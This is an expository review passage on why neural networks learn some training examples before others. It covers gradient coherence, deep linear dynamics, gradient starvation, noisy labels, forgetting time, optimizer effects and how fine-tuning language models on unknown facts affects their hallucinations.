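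For neural networks, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, give the corresponding update. One small step changes the output f on an input x approximately as follows:

f_new(x) ≈ f(x) − η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × ∂lossᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)

K(x, xᵢ) is now the tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on x and xᵢ. If the kernel stays nearly constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed eigenvalues. In ordinary training the kernel changes, and George and colleagues found that the easy-first order is more pronounced when it does.

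The eigenvalue account gives exact speeds only for small steps, squared loss and a constant kernel. It may explain why the order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels. Shuffling does not initially change K, but it moves much of the error into patterns with small eigenvalues. If many of these eigenvalues are nearly equal, as four of the five are in the example above, small random differences between runs can determine which images the network fits first.

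However, the account takes K as given. K depends on the architecture, and the equations don't explain why two photographs of horses should produce similar gradients in a convolutional network. They also can't predict which images would be easy for another kind of learner, such as AdaBoost.

### Measured coherence on ImageNet

To test whether easy examples really share gradient directions, Chatterjee and Zielinski defined a measure of gradient coherence:

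α = |average gradient|² / average of |gradient|²

α equals 1 if all gradients are identical, and 1/m if m gradients are perpendicular to one another. They multiply α by m and interpret the product as the average number of examples in the sample that one example helps, including itself. For the four easy examples above, the product is 2.5, the factor that came from sharing.

They measured this number for a ResNet-50 on samples of 50,000 ImageNet images. It started near 1, rose to about 40 within a few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss fell, and returned to about 1 at the end. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the number usually stayed below 5.

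Next they trained eight networks to 50% training accuracy and counted how many of them misclassified each training image. All eight were right on 252,186 images and all eight were wrong on 248,551. If their errors had been independent, each group would have contained about 5,000 images. The researchers then built two datasets of 550,000 images each. "Easy ImageNet" contained images that at most three networks had misclassified, and "Hard ImageNet" contained images that at least five had misclassified. A new network trained on the easy set had considerably higher coherence than one trained on the hard set, and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

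Easy images might also be easier to learn on their own, for example because they produce larger gradients. To check this, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one image at a time and counted the steps until its loss fell below 0.05. The average was 43.12 steps for 500 images that all eight networks had classified correctly and 40.76 for 500 that all eight had missed, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that an example's difficulty comes only from its relation to the rest of the training set. The result is evidence against the larger-gradient explanation, but because each image was trained on alone, it can't show whether hard examples are hard because other examples don't support them or because other examples conflict with them.

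They also used the two datasets to test the rival idea that gradient descent tries simple functions before complex ones. If so, they reasoned, hard examples should lie close to the final boundary between classes, and a network trained only on them should learn that boundary well enough to classify the easy ones. But the network trained on Hard ImageNet got only 17% of the easy test images right, compared with 71% for the network trained on Easy ImageNet. They suggest that the learned function grows more complex simply because it fits more examples over time.

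This is weaker evidence against simplicity than it seems. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks learn some classes before others, so the easy and hard sets probably contain different proportions of each class. That difference alone would lower accuracy when a network moves from one set to the other. The hard set probably also contains more wrong labels. The two ideas are also compatible, because a pattern that a linear classifier can detect in the pixels of thousands of images would also give those images similar gradients. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier explains most of a network's early performance fits both ideas.

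A high α over a whole network does not prove that the data contain shared patterns. With AlexNet, α also reached 40 on random pixels, although later in training than on real images. It was close to 1 in the first layer, which suggests that the network memorized the images there, while the later layers treated them all alike and raised the average. All of Chatterjee and Zielinski's experiments on real data used images, and they leave language and speech to future work.

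### Suppressing the weak directions

If the network uses weak gradient directions to fit isolated examples, removing those directions should prevent it from fitting those examples and leave the others mostly unaffected. Replacing the average gradient with the median does this in the five-example case. Only one example has a non-zero gradient for each private weight, so the median there is zero. Four of the five agree on the common weight, so the median there is non-zero.

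Chatterjee and Zielinski first tried a milder version on MNIST with some labels randomized. For each weight separately, they sorted the 100 gradient values in a batch and clipped the most extreme ones. When they clipped the eight highest and eight lowest, training accuracy stayed below the share of images with correct labels, so the network largely avoided memorizing the wrong labels.

They used a method that needed less computation for ImageNet. They computed the gradients of three small batches of 256 images and updated each weight with the median of the three values. The comparison run used the average and was otherwise identical.

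| Training images | Gap between training and test accuracy, average | Same gap, median |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

When half of the images were noise, the network trained with the average gradient learned nearly all the images, but it learned the noise images later. The network trained with the median gradient learned the real images and almost none of the noise, and it learned nothing when all the images were noise. This is stronger evidence than the coherence measurements because the researchers changed only how the gradients were combined, and the effect depended on the kind of image.

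On the fully real dataset, the median slowed training only slightly, and only after the network had learned about half of the images. Training accuracy still came close to 100%. So most hard photographs can't be as isolated as the hard example in the linear model. They must share less with other images than easy photographs do, but enough that the median doesn't filter out their gradients.

### What depth adds

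Besides similarities between examples, having several layers makes a network learn strong patterns first, even when all the layers are linear. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently because each connection from input to output is a product of weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for a network with two layers of weights, squared loss, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is. If a and b are the strengths with which the first and second layer represent a mode, then

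τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's strength. If both start equal and small, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is a sigmoid that stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly, and levels off at s. A mode takes time (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to get from a small starting value ε to within ε of s, so the network learns strong modes first.

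If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong one reaches half of its final value at t = 1.04τ and the weak one at t = 3.45τ. When the strong one has reached 90% of its final value, the weak one is still at 1.4%. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that in a single-layer network, each mode instead follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)). Both modes then reach half of their final values at t = 0.69τ, so neither is learned first. The five-example model had only one layer but still learned in order because its inputs shared a feature and were therefore correlated.

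Chatterjee and Zielinski added depth to their linear example by making each feature's weight the product of two trainable numbers. If we do the same for the five examples above and start every number at 0.01, the error reaches 0.1 at about t = 7.1 for the easy examples and t = 28.5 for the hard one. The hard example now takes four times as long as the easy ones instead of five, but the periods in which they are learned overlap much less. When the easy errors reach 0.1, the hard error is still 0.998, whereas in the single-layer model it had already fallen to 0.63. Depth also makes the network rely more on the feature the easy examples share, whose final weight rises from 0.8 to 0.999, while the weight of each easy example's private feature falls from 0.2 to 0.001.

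In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues used this theory to explain why networks, like children, learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In a small dataset with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the items' properties than the distinction between birds and fish. The animal-plant distinction therefore has a larger singular value, so the network learns it first.

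George and colleagues note that the number of modes cannot exceed the number of outputs, so there are at most ten on CIFAR-10 and only one when the network has a single output. The theory can therefore explain why a network learns some classes before others, but not why it learns one image of a horse before another. To describe how a network learns individual examples, George and colleagues analysed a different model, in which the modes are patterns across the training examples, as in the eigenvalue account above.

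The sigmoid resembles the loss curves of single tokens in language models but doesn't match them exactly. In the deep linear network, a mode that the network learns ten times later also takes about ten times as long to rise. However, when Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the drops in loss had nearly the same shape in every group.

### Stepwise learning in nonlinear networks

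Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with a non-linear activation function, and its learning curves came close to the linear solution. They warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem. Researchers have since tried to extend the result to non-linear networks, mostly under the name saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the loss barely falls until the weights have moved far enough along one direction for the network to escape. The loss then drops, and the network approaches the next saddle.

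*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a precise version for linear networks. If the initial weights have size ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ. Smaller initial weights therefore separate these moves more clearly. While the network is near a saddle, its predictions contain only the strongest modes, at full strength.

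For two-layer non-linear networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives a similar rule for labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. The network stays near each direction's saddle for a time of about log(d)/λ, where d is the number of input dimensions and λ is an eigenvalue of the average of y·x·xᵀ. This matrix weights products of input features by the label y, so the learning speeds depend on how the inputs relate to the labels as well as to one another. The learning order would then change with the labels, in line with what Hacohen and colleagues saw after shuffling the labels. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) unifies several earlier analyses of two-layer networks in a framework that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss.

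Much less is known about deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies only the escape from the first saddle, and notes that earlier proofs for deep non-linear networks worked by showing that the network behaves like a linear one. Experiments have found several plateaus in the training of deep non-linear networks, but according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that these networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training remains an open problem. These theories also assume very small initial weights. They describe the order in which a network learns features, so predicting when it will learn a particular example also requires knowing which features that example needs.

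The order also depends on the update rule. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then updates them with the gradient from that point. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) analyses this method in a simple multi-layer linear classifier and finds that it amplifies weak features first and strong ones later. The paper also reports that ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce this reversal. Gradient descent therefore learns strong patterns first on suitable data, but not every method that lowers the loss does.

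### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns early can slow or prevent the learning of other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them, the network soon uses the frequent feature to correctly classify the examples that have both. As the errors on those examples shrink, so does the gradient that would have taught the network the rarer feature.

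A small example shows how a strong feature can limit how much a classifier learns about a weaker one. Suppose a two-class classifier is trained on examples in which a strong feature has the value 3, a weak feature has the value 1, and both indicate the correct class. The strong feature's weight grows three times as fast as the weak one's. Its contribution to the score grows nine times as fast, because the larger weight is multiplied by a larger value. When the score reaches 4.6, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and the strong feature has contributed 4.14 of the score and the weak one 0.46. Very little error remains, so the weak feature's weight grows slowly from then on. On an example with only the weak feature, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of just 0.61. If the strong feature indicates the wrong class, the classifier gives that class a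 probability of about 0.98.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of different strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network with a constant tangent kernel.

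In one of their experiments, the network had to learn a curved boundary between two groups of points on a plane. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them by a small margin, the network learned to use only that coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large class scores. In their theory, this removes the interaction between features during learning. They tested it on coloured MNIST digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases.

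| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A quarter of the labels were wrong, so even a network that read every digit correctly would have scored only 75%. On images with colour but no digit, both networks trained on coloured images were right 9.4% of the time, so spectral decoupling hadn't removed the colour feature. The ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers. The network trained with spectral decoupling was much less certain, and when a digit was visible, its shape could outweigh the colour. However, the researchers chose the settings for this task with access to the test conditions, which isn't possible in most applications.

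The task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst-performing group. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on that group to 83.2%, with a small loss in overall accuracy.

Despite starvation, a network can fit the rare examples in its training set, because a misclassified photograph of a blond man still has a large error and a large gradient. But starvation removes the help from other examples. The network could have learned what blond hair looks like from photographs of blond women, but if it already classifies them correctly by their other features, they contribute little to the gradient. The network may then fit the few blond men by details specific to each photograph, which help little with new photographs of blond men.

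*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes another reason why a neglected feature can be hard to recover. If a network learns early to ignore some dimension of the input, that dimension produces almost no activity in later layers. The gradients of the weights for that dimension are then weak, even when much error remains. The same thing happens in the deep linear network, where neither factor in the product of weights can grow quickly while the other is close to zero.

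### How the force shifts to hard examples

As a network fits its easy examples, the gradient comes increasingly from the hard ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence of one training example on the prediction for another into three factors: the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label, the similarity of the two examples as measured by the tangent kernel, and a normalization that depends on the current prediction. The gap drives the update, and the other two factors determine where it acts and how strongly.

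Suppose a network initially gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 on each of 95 easy and 5 hard examples. The error on that class is one minus this probability, or 0.90 for each example at the start. Once the easy examples reach 0.99, their errors add up to 95 × 0.01 = 0.95. If the hard ones are still at 0.10, their errors add up to 5 × 0.90 = 4.5, which is 83% of the total.

| Probability of the correct class, easy examples | Sum of errors, easy examples | Sum of errors, hard examples | Share from the hard examples |
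|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 0.095 | 4.5 | 98% |

The hard examples' own errors are the same in every row. Their share grows only because the other errors shrink.

How far a group of examples moves the weights depends on the directions of their gradients as well as the size of their errors. Suppose that equal errors produce gradients of equal length, that the 95 easy gradients all point the same way, and that the five hard ones are perpendicular to them and to one another. At a probability of 0.99, the easy gradients add up to a length of 0.95 and the hard ones to 0.90 × √5 = 2.01. The hard examples therefore move the weights about twice as far as the easy ones, although their total error is nearly five times as large. A single hard example now moves the weights almost as far as all 95 easy ones together.

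Easy examples can still help preserve what the network has learned about them. If a step towards fitting a hard example lowers their probabilities from 0.99 to 0.98, their combined push on the weights doubles, and it acts in a single direction. This may be why Toneva and colleagues' network lost so little accuracy on never-forgotten images while it trained only on forgettable ones. Because the never-forgotten images were left out of that training, though, the push had to come from forgettable images that share features with them.

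The shift also explains why coherence falls late in training. Chatterjee and Zielinski show that if only a fraction q of the examples still have a gradient, α is q times its value for those examples alone. With one example in twenty left, α is a twentieth of that value, even if the remaining examples are as similar to one another as before. Late updates therefore depend on a few examples, and changing one of these alters the finished network more than changing an easy one would. The researchers see this as a reason stopping training early can reduce overfitting.

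The shift requires every example to come with a correct answer to learn from, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that easier problem sets tended to produce larger gradients in reinforcement learning. In its experiments, language models with about three billion parameters learned much more slowly from hard problems alone than from the full set.

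## Controlled experiments: altered labels, data and training rules

If a network learns an example early because other examples support its label, then removing that support or changing how the training rule combines gradients should change the order in which the network learns examples. Researchers have tested both predictions by altering one part of training and keeping the rest the same.

### Real and random data

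In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared ordinary image datasets with random ones. They made one random version by drawing every label at random and another by replacing the images with random noise. A large enough network can fit either version completely, although nothing connects the inputs with the labels.

Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. On noise images, the error rates differed no more than they would by chance if all examples were equally hard. With random labels, the differences were much smaller than on real data but larger than chance. They take this as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns.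 For example, two similar images may receive the same random label, so that learning one helps the network learn the other. Hacohen and colleagues no longer found a common learning order after shuffling labels, but some of that order may remain.

Random data also took longer to fit, and the extra time grew with the size of the dataset. The network has to memorize each new random example separately, whereas a new real image often contains something it has already learned.

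The researchers then randomized only 20 to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. During the same period, a tiny change to the pixels could alter the predicted class of a steeply rising share of validation images, so the boundaries between classes had moved closer to ordinary images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels but had little effect on accuracy on real data.

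*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) notes that Arpit and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping and flipping images. Their results may therefore not describe ordinary training exactly. A later experiment also supports the contrast between real and random labels. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still made substantially different predictions on new images. Networks trained on real labels tend to agree on new images, even when their predictions are wrong.

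### Early learning with wrong labels

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

Early learning works despite so many wrong labels because the wrong labels differ from one another. Suppose 40% of the dog photographs have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The other 60% are still labeled "dog", and each wrong label appears on only about 4.4%. The features that dog photographs share are therefore still linked mainly to the right class. If all the wrong labels were "cat", the lead of "dog" over the next most common label would be much smaller.

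Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier. Their data form two clouds of points, one for each class, and a share Δ of the labels comes from coin tosses. Half of the tosses give the right label, so most labels are correct for any Δ below one. At the start, every example has an error p − y of about the same size. The average gradient then points in the direction that separates the clouds, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes, even for mislabelled points. The errors on correctly labelled points shrink, while those on mislabelled points grow. The mislabelled points eventually dominate the gradient, and the classifier uses the remaining dimensions to memorize them. The proof requires the data to have almost as many dimensions as there are training points.

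If this shift in the gradient causes memorization, preventing the shift should prevent memorization too. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − Σₖ pₖtₖ)

Here t is a set of target probabilities for the example, computed from the network's earlier outputs. The term is lowest when the current probabilities p agree with t.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and p and t are both 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 each for "cat" and "horse". Cross-entropy gives an error of 0.90 on the dog score, which pushes that score down. With λ = 2, the added term contributes −0.83, leaving only 0.07. For a correctly labelled dog with the same probabilities, the added term changes the error from −0.10 to −0.93, so the photograph continues to influence the updates. In the experiment with 40% wrong labels, the network trained with this loss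 did not memorize the wrong labels, and it predicted the true classes of both correctly and wrongly labelled images with high accuracy.

The method relies on early predictions being right. If the network at first gets a rare but correctly labelled image wrong, the same term would hold back learning of the correct label. Methods that use the early loss to pick out examples that are probably labelled correctly have a related problem. As Liu and colleagues point out, these examples tend to be the easy ones, which have small gradients and may not be varied enough to learn from.

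### Forgetting during training on new data

A late learning time can't show whether an example is mislabelled or just unusual. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) separated the two by measuring when a network forgets each example. They split a dataset into two random halves and trained a network on one half until it classified every example in that half correctly. They then continued training on the other half alone and recorded a forgetting time for each example from the first half, defined as the epoch of this further training after which the network never classifies the example correctly again.

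Suppose the original half contains a horse labelled "ship". The other half contains many correctly labelled horses, and each of them moves the prediction for this image back towards "horse". An image from a very rare group has hardly any similar images in the new data, so its prediction changes little. The researchers also consider complex examples, which belong to groups that need a more complicated rule or more data to learn. These do have similar images in the new data, which support the correct label.

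Maini and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier continues training on new data, there is a stage at which it no longer predicts the mislabelled example's wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. With unlimited training it forgets the rare example too, because its final weights depend only on the new data, but it still classifies complex examples correctly. In an artificial dataset with all of these groups, a trained network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all.

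They also tested each type of difficulty on real images:

- For wrong labels, they changed 10% of the labels in each half of CIFAR-10. The network learned many mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones. During the further training it soon forgot the mislabelled images, but it never forgot a large share of the others.
- For complexity, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and again changed 10% of the labels. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but forgetting time clearly separated the two.
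- For rarity, they built 20 classes from CIFAR-100, each with five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned larger subgroups earlier, but forgetting time had almost no relation to subgroup size.

The evidence on real images is therefore strong for mislabelled examples and weaker for the difference between rare and complex ones. Even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half, so its members had similar images in the new data. The evidence that networks forget truly isolated examples slowly comes mainly from the artificial dataset and the proof.

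The researchers compared forgetting time with earlier measures by using each one to detect the labels they had changed. Each score below is the probability that a measure ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.973 |
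| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 | 0.377 |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Average probability of the label | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.965 |
| Forgetting time on new data | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues summarize the CIFAR-10 result as 0.94 for forgetting time and 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during the original training. That range leaves out the average probability of the label, which scored slightly higher than forgetting time. On CIFAR-100, the share of epochs with a correct prediction also scored higher than forgetting time. Forgetting time is clearly better than learning time at finding wrong labels on natural images, but it isn't always the best single measure. Combining the two gave the highest or joint-highest score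 in every column. Forgetting events did worst, probably because the network learns mislabelled examples so late that it has little time left to forget them.

On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the training images that the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the quickly forgotten images did less harm than random removal, and when noise was added, removing them raised test accuracy. So many late-learned images are useful, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results from removing images from SVHN.

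The method also works on text. The researchers trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ten quickly forgotten sentences they list were all mislabelled, such as "Lacks depth" with a positive label. But networks can also quickly forget correctly labelled examples. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes soon forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones, which suggests that it had relied on the background.

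Forgetting time was more stable than learning time, with a correlation between random seeds of 0.81 for forgetting and 0.52 for learning. But forgetting time depends on the learning rate of the further training. If the rate is very small, the network can learn the new data without forgetting the old, and if it is very large, the network may forget everything.

### Training with nearly fixed features

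The experiments above changed the data. George and colleagues instead kept the data and the initial weights the same and limited how much the network's internal features could change. They replaced the network's output f with

f_α(x) = f₀(x) + α × (f(x) − f₀(x))

where f₀ is the output before training, and they divided the learning rate by α². Ordinary training has α = 1. With α = 100, a tiny change in the weights is enough to produce a large change in the output. The tangent kernel then hardly changes, and the network trains almost like a linear model.

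They trained both versions on CIFAR-10 and sorted the images into ten groups by held-out accuracy. The near-linear version needed 1,000 epochs instead of 200, so they compared the two at equal average loss. Both versions learned the groups in the same order, but the differences between groups were larger with ordinary training. Once the ordinary version had learned the easiest images well, it was further behind on the hardest ones than the near-linear version was at the same average loss.

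When 15% of the labels were wrong, both the near-linear and the ordinary network began by learning only the correct labels, while their loss on the wrong ones rose. The near-linear network began to memorize wrong labels when its loss on correctly labelled images had fallen to 1.5, and the ordinary network when its loss on them had fallen to 1.25. The ordinary network also reached a lower test loss.

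A stronger preference for easy examples is a disadvantage when the feature that makes them easy is misleading. On the celebrity photographs that Pezeshki and colleagues also used, the ordinary network at first relied more on gender to predict hair colour than the near-linear network did. It also relied more on the background at first to tell water birds from land birds, which usually appear against matching backgrounds. The difference in test accuracy mostly disappeared later in training.

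George and colleagues also solved a simple model in which feature learning reverses the order in which examples are learned. Suppose two examples have separate features with values 2 and 1, and labels 0.5 and 4. In near-linear training, the learning speed is proportional to the square of the feature value, so the model learns the first example four times as fast as the second. With feature learning, the speed is proportional to the feature value times the label, which gives 1 and 4, so the model learns the second example four times as fast as the first. The similarities between inputs at the start of training therefore don't always determine the order, because the labels can change which features grow.

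### A different update rule

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, changed how the optimizer scales the gradient. Their update for each weight is

Δw = −η × m / (v + ε)ᵖ

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. With p = 0, this is close to gradient descent with momentum. With p = 0.5, it is close to Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. A larger p gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients are usually small.

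This should help features that few examples share. On an artificial task, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the scaling factor for rare, uninformative features to that for common, informative ones. At equal training loss, the ratio rose from 1.00 at p = 0 to 5.09 at p = 0.5, but stayed between 2.55 and 2.62 when they varied the learning rate tenfold. So p changed which features the network trained on, while the learning rate mostly changed how fast it trained.

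They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with eight values of p from −0.4 to 0.3, and counted the 10% of training images with the highest final loss as hard. At the lower of two learning rates, neighbouring values of p shared about 28 to 45% of their hard images, and the two extreme values shared about 22%. Two random sets of the same size would share 10%. (The paper's equivalent Jaccard overlaps are 0.16 to 0.29 for neighbouring values and 0.125 for the extremes.)

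These figures probably overstate how much the update rule matters. At p = 0.3, the average training loss was 0.0007, so even the hard tenth averaged at most 0.007. When losses are this small, slight fluctuations can determine which images count as hard, as in Kishida and Nakayama's comparison. The study also measured final loss, which is weak evidence of which images the network learned first.

The change was clearer on test images. Between p = −0.4 and p = 0.3, the median test loss fell from 0.220 to 0.003, while the share of images with a loss above 5 rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. A loss of 5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 77.6% to 77.1%. Some of the change in test loss may come from how closely the network had fitted its training set, because on the artificial task the differences in test loss nearly disappeared when training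 loss was equal.

Maini and colleagues saw a more direct effect on learning time when they trained with Adam. Their network learned examples of different difficulty at more similar times, as Jiang and colleagues had also found, but forgetting time still identified the mislabelled ones. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks learn examples in a shared order under many optimizers. That doesn't rule out Adam's effect, because networks trained with one optimizer can agree with one another even if a different optimizer would give a different order.

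### Rules and exceptions

In natural data, hard examples are often also rare. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* avoids this by using only eight stimuli, drawings of insects with three features that each have two forms. One feature, such as the wings, correctly classifies six of the insects. The other two insects are exceptions, which a learner can classify correctly only by combining features. In the standard condition, each block of 48 trials contained 36 rule trials and 12 exception trials, so each exception appeared as often as each insect that followed the rule.

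The researchers taught the task to 207 people and trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials. Both the people and the networks learned the rule first. The networks passed 60% accuracy on rule stimuli after a median of 48 trials and on exceptions after 144. Before that, accuracy on exceptions fell below chance, to 44% for people in the first block, because learners were applying the rule to them. All 63 networks in the standard condition showed this dip. Exceptions are like mislabelled images early in training, since the shared pattern predicts the opposite of their label, but an exception's features do contain the information needed to classify it.

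Changing the order of the trials changed how many learners mastered the exceptions:

| Order of trials | People using the rule and exceptions at test | Networks doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions gradually added | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions gradually removed | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Each stimulus appeared the same number of times in all three conditions. The disadvantage of removing exceptions came partly from recency, at least in the networks, where the disadvantage disappeared after one more balanced block of trials. The benefit of gradually adding exceptions remained.

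In a further experiment, 1,027 people first learned a different task, which required only one feature in one version and a combination of two in the other. Adding exceptions gradually helped more after the one-feature version, in both people and networks. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the earlier task no longer affected this benefit. This supports the idea that the one-feature version had made the internal features too simple. The resemblance between people and networks is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match human accuracy.

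### New facts in language models

Researchers can also establish the difficulty of examples before fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model on a smaller dataset, by testing which questions the model can already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions such as where a place is located or who founded an organization. They collected 170 answers to each question under varied prompts and classified the fact as unknown if none was correct.

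The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data barely changed accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs the model had fitted everything, and the more unknown facts it had trained on, the worse it did on the test questions.

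A linear equation described accuracy well across epochs and datasets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted / all facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted / all facts)

If half of the training facts are unknown, fitting all of them should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. On such a dataset, accuracy actually fell 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training. A similar equation held for kinds of question absent from fine-tuning.

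The model was losing facts it had learned earlier. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on test questions it had reliably answered at first fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the end. So late examples can do damage even when their labels are correct. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, while the share it answered fell slightly, from 58.7% to 55.6%.

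Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with two families of open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts left out of training rose to 93% within two epochs, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained only on known facts.

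However, Kaplan and colleagues dispute the original explanation, Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. Such a habit should develop equally in both cases, but with a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily, from 2.1 to 10.3 points, with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places.

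This fits the gradient account, in which an update for one example changes the output on another in proportion to their similarity. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the answer for Milan towards Greece. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, a fact is less likely to be forgotten if it had a larger margin before fine-tuning. Similarity between place names less obviously explains the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated kinds of question, so a habit of answering may still contribute.

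Kaplan and colleagues penalized changes from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model, which reduced the loss to about 2 points and barely affected how many new facts the model learned. Like Liu and colleagues' method, this penalty uses early predictions to limit what late examples can change.

The harm also depends on how the unknown facts are distributed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with four types of knowledge, in which the researchers replaced a growing share of one type with unknown facts. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply. When they also removed the known facts of that type, even a small number of unknown ones caused many false answers.

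*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a test of a model trained on biographies of 64,000 artificial people. When asked about people who were not in its training data, the model was overconfident in its false answers, but less confident than it was about people it had learned about.

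## Confidence of single examples, followed through training

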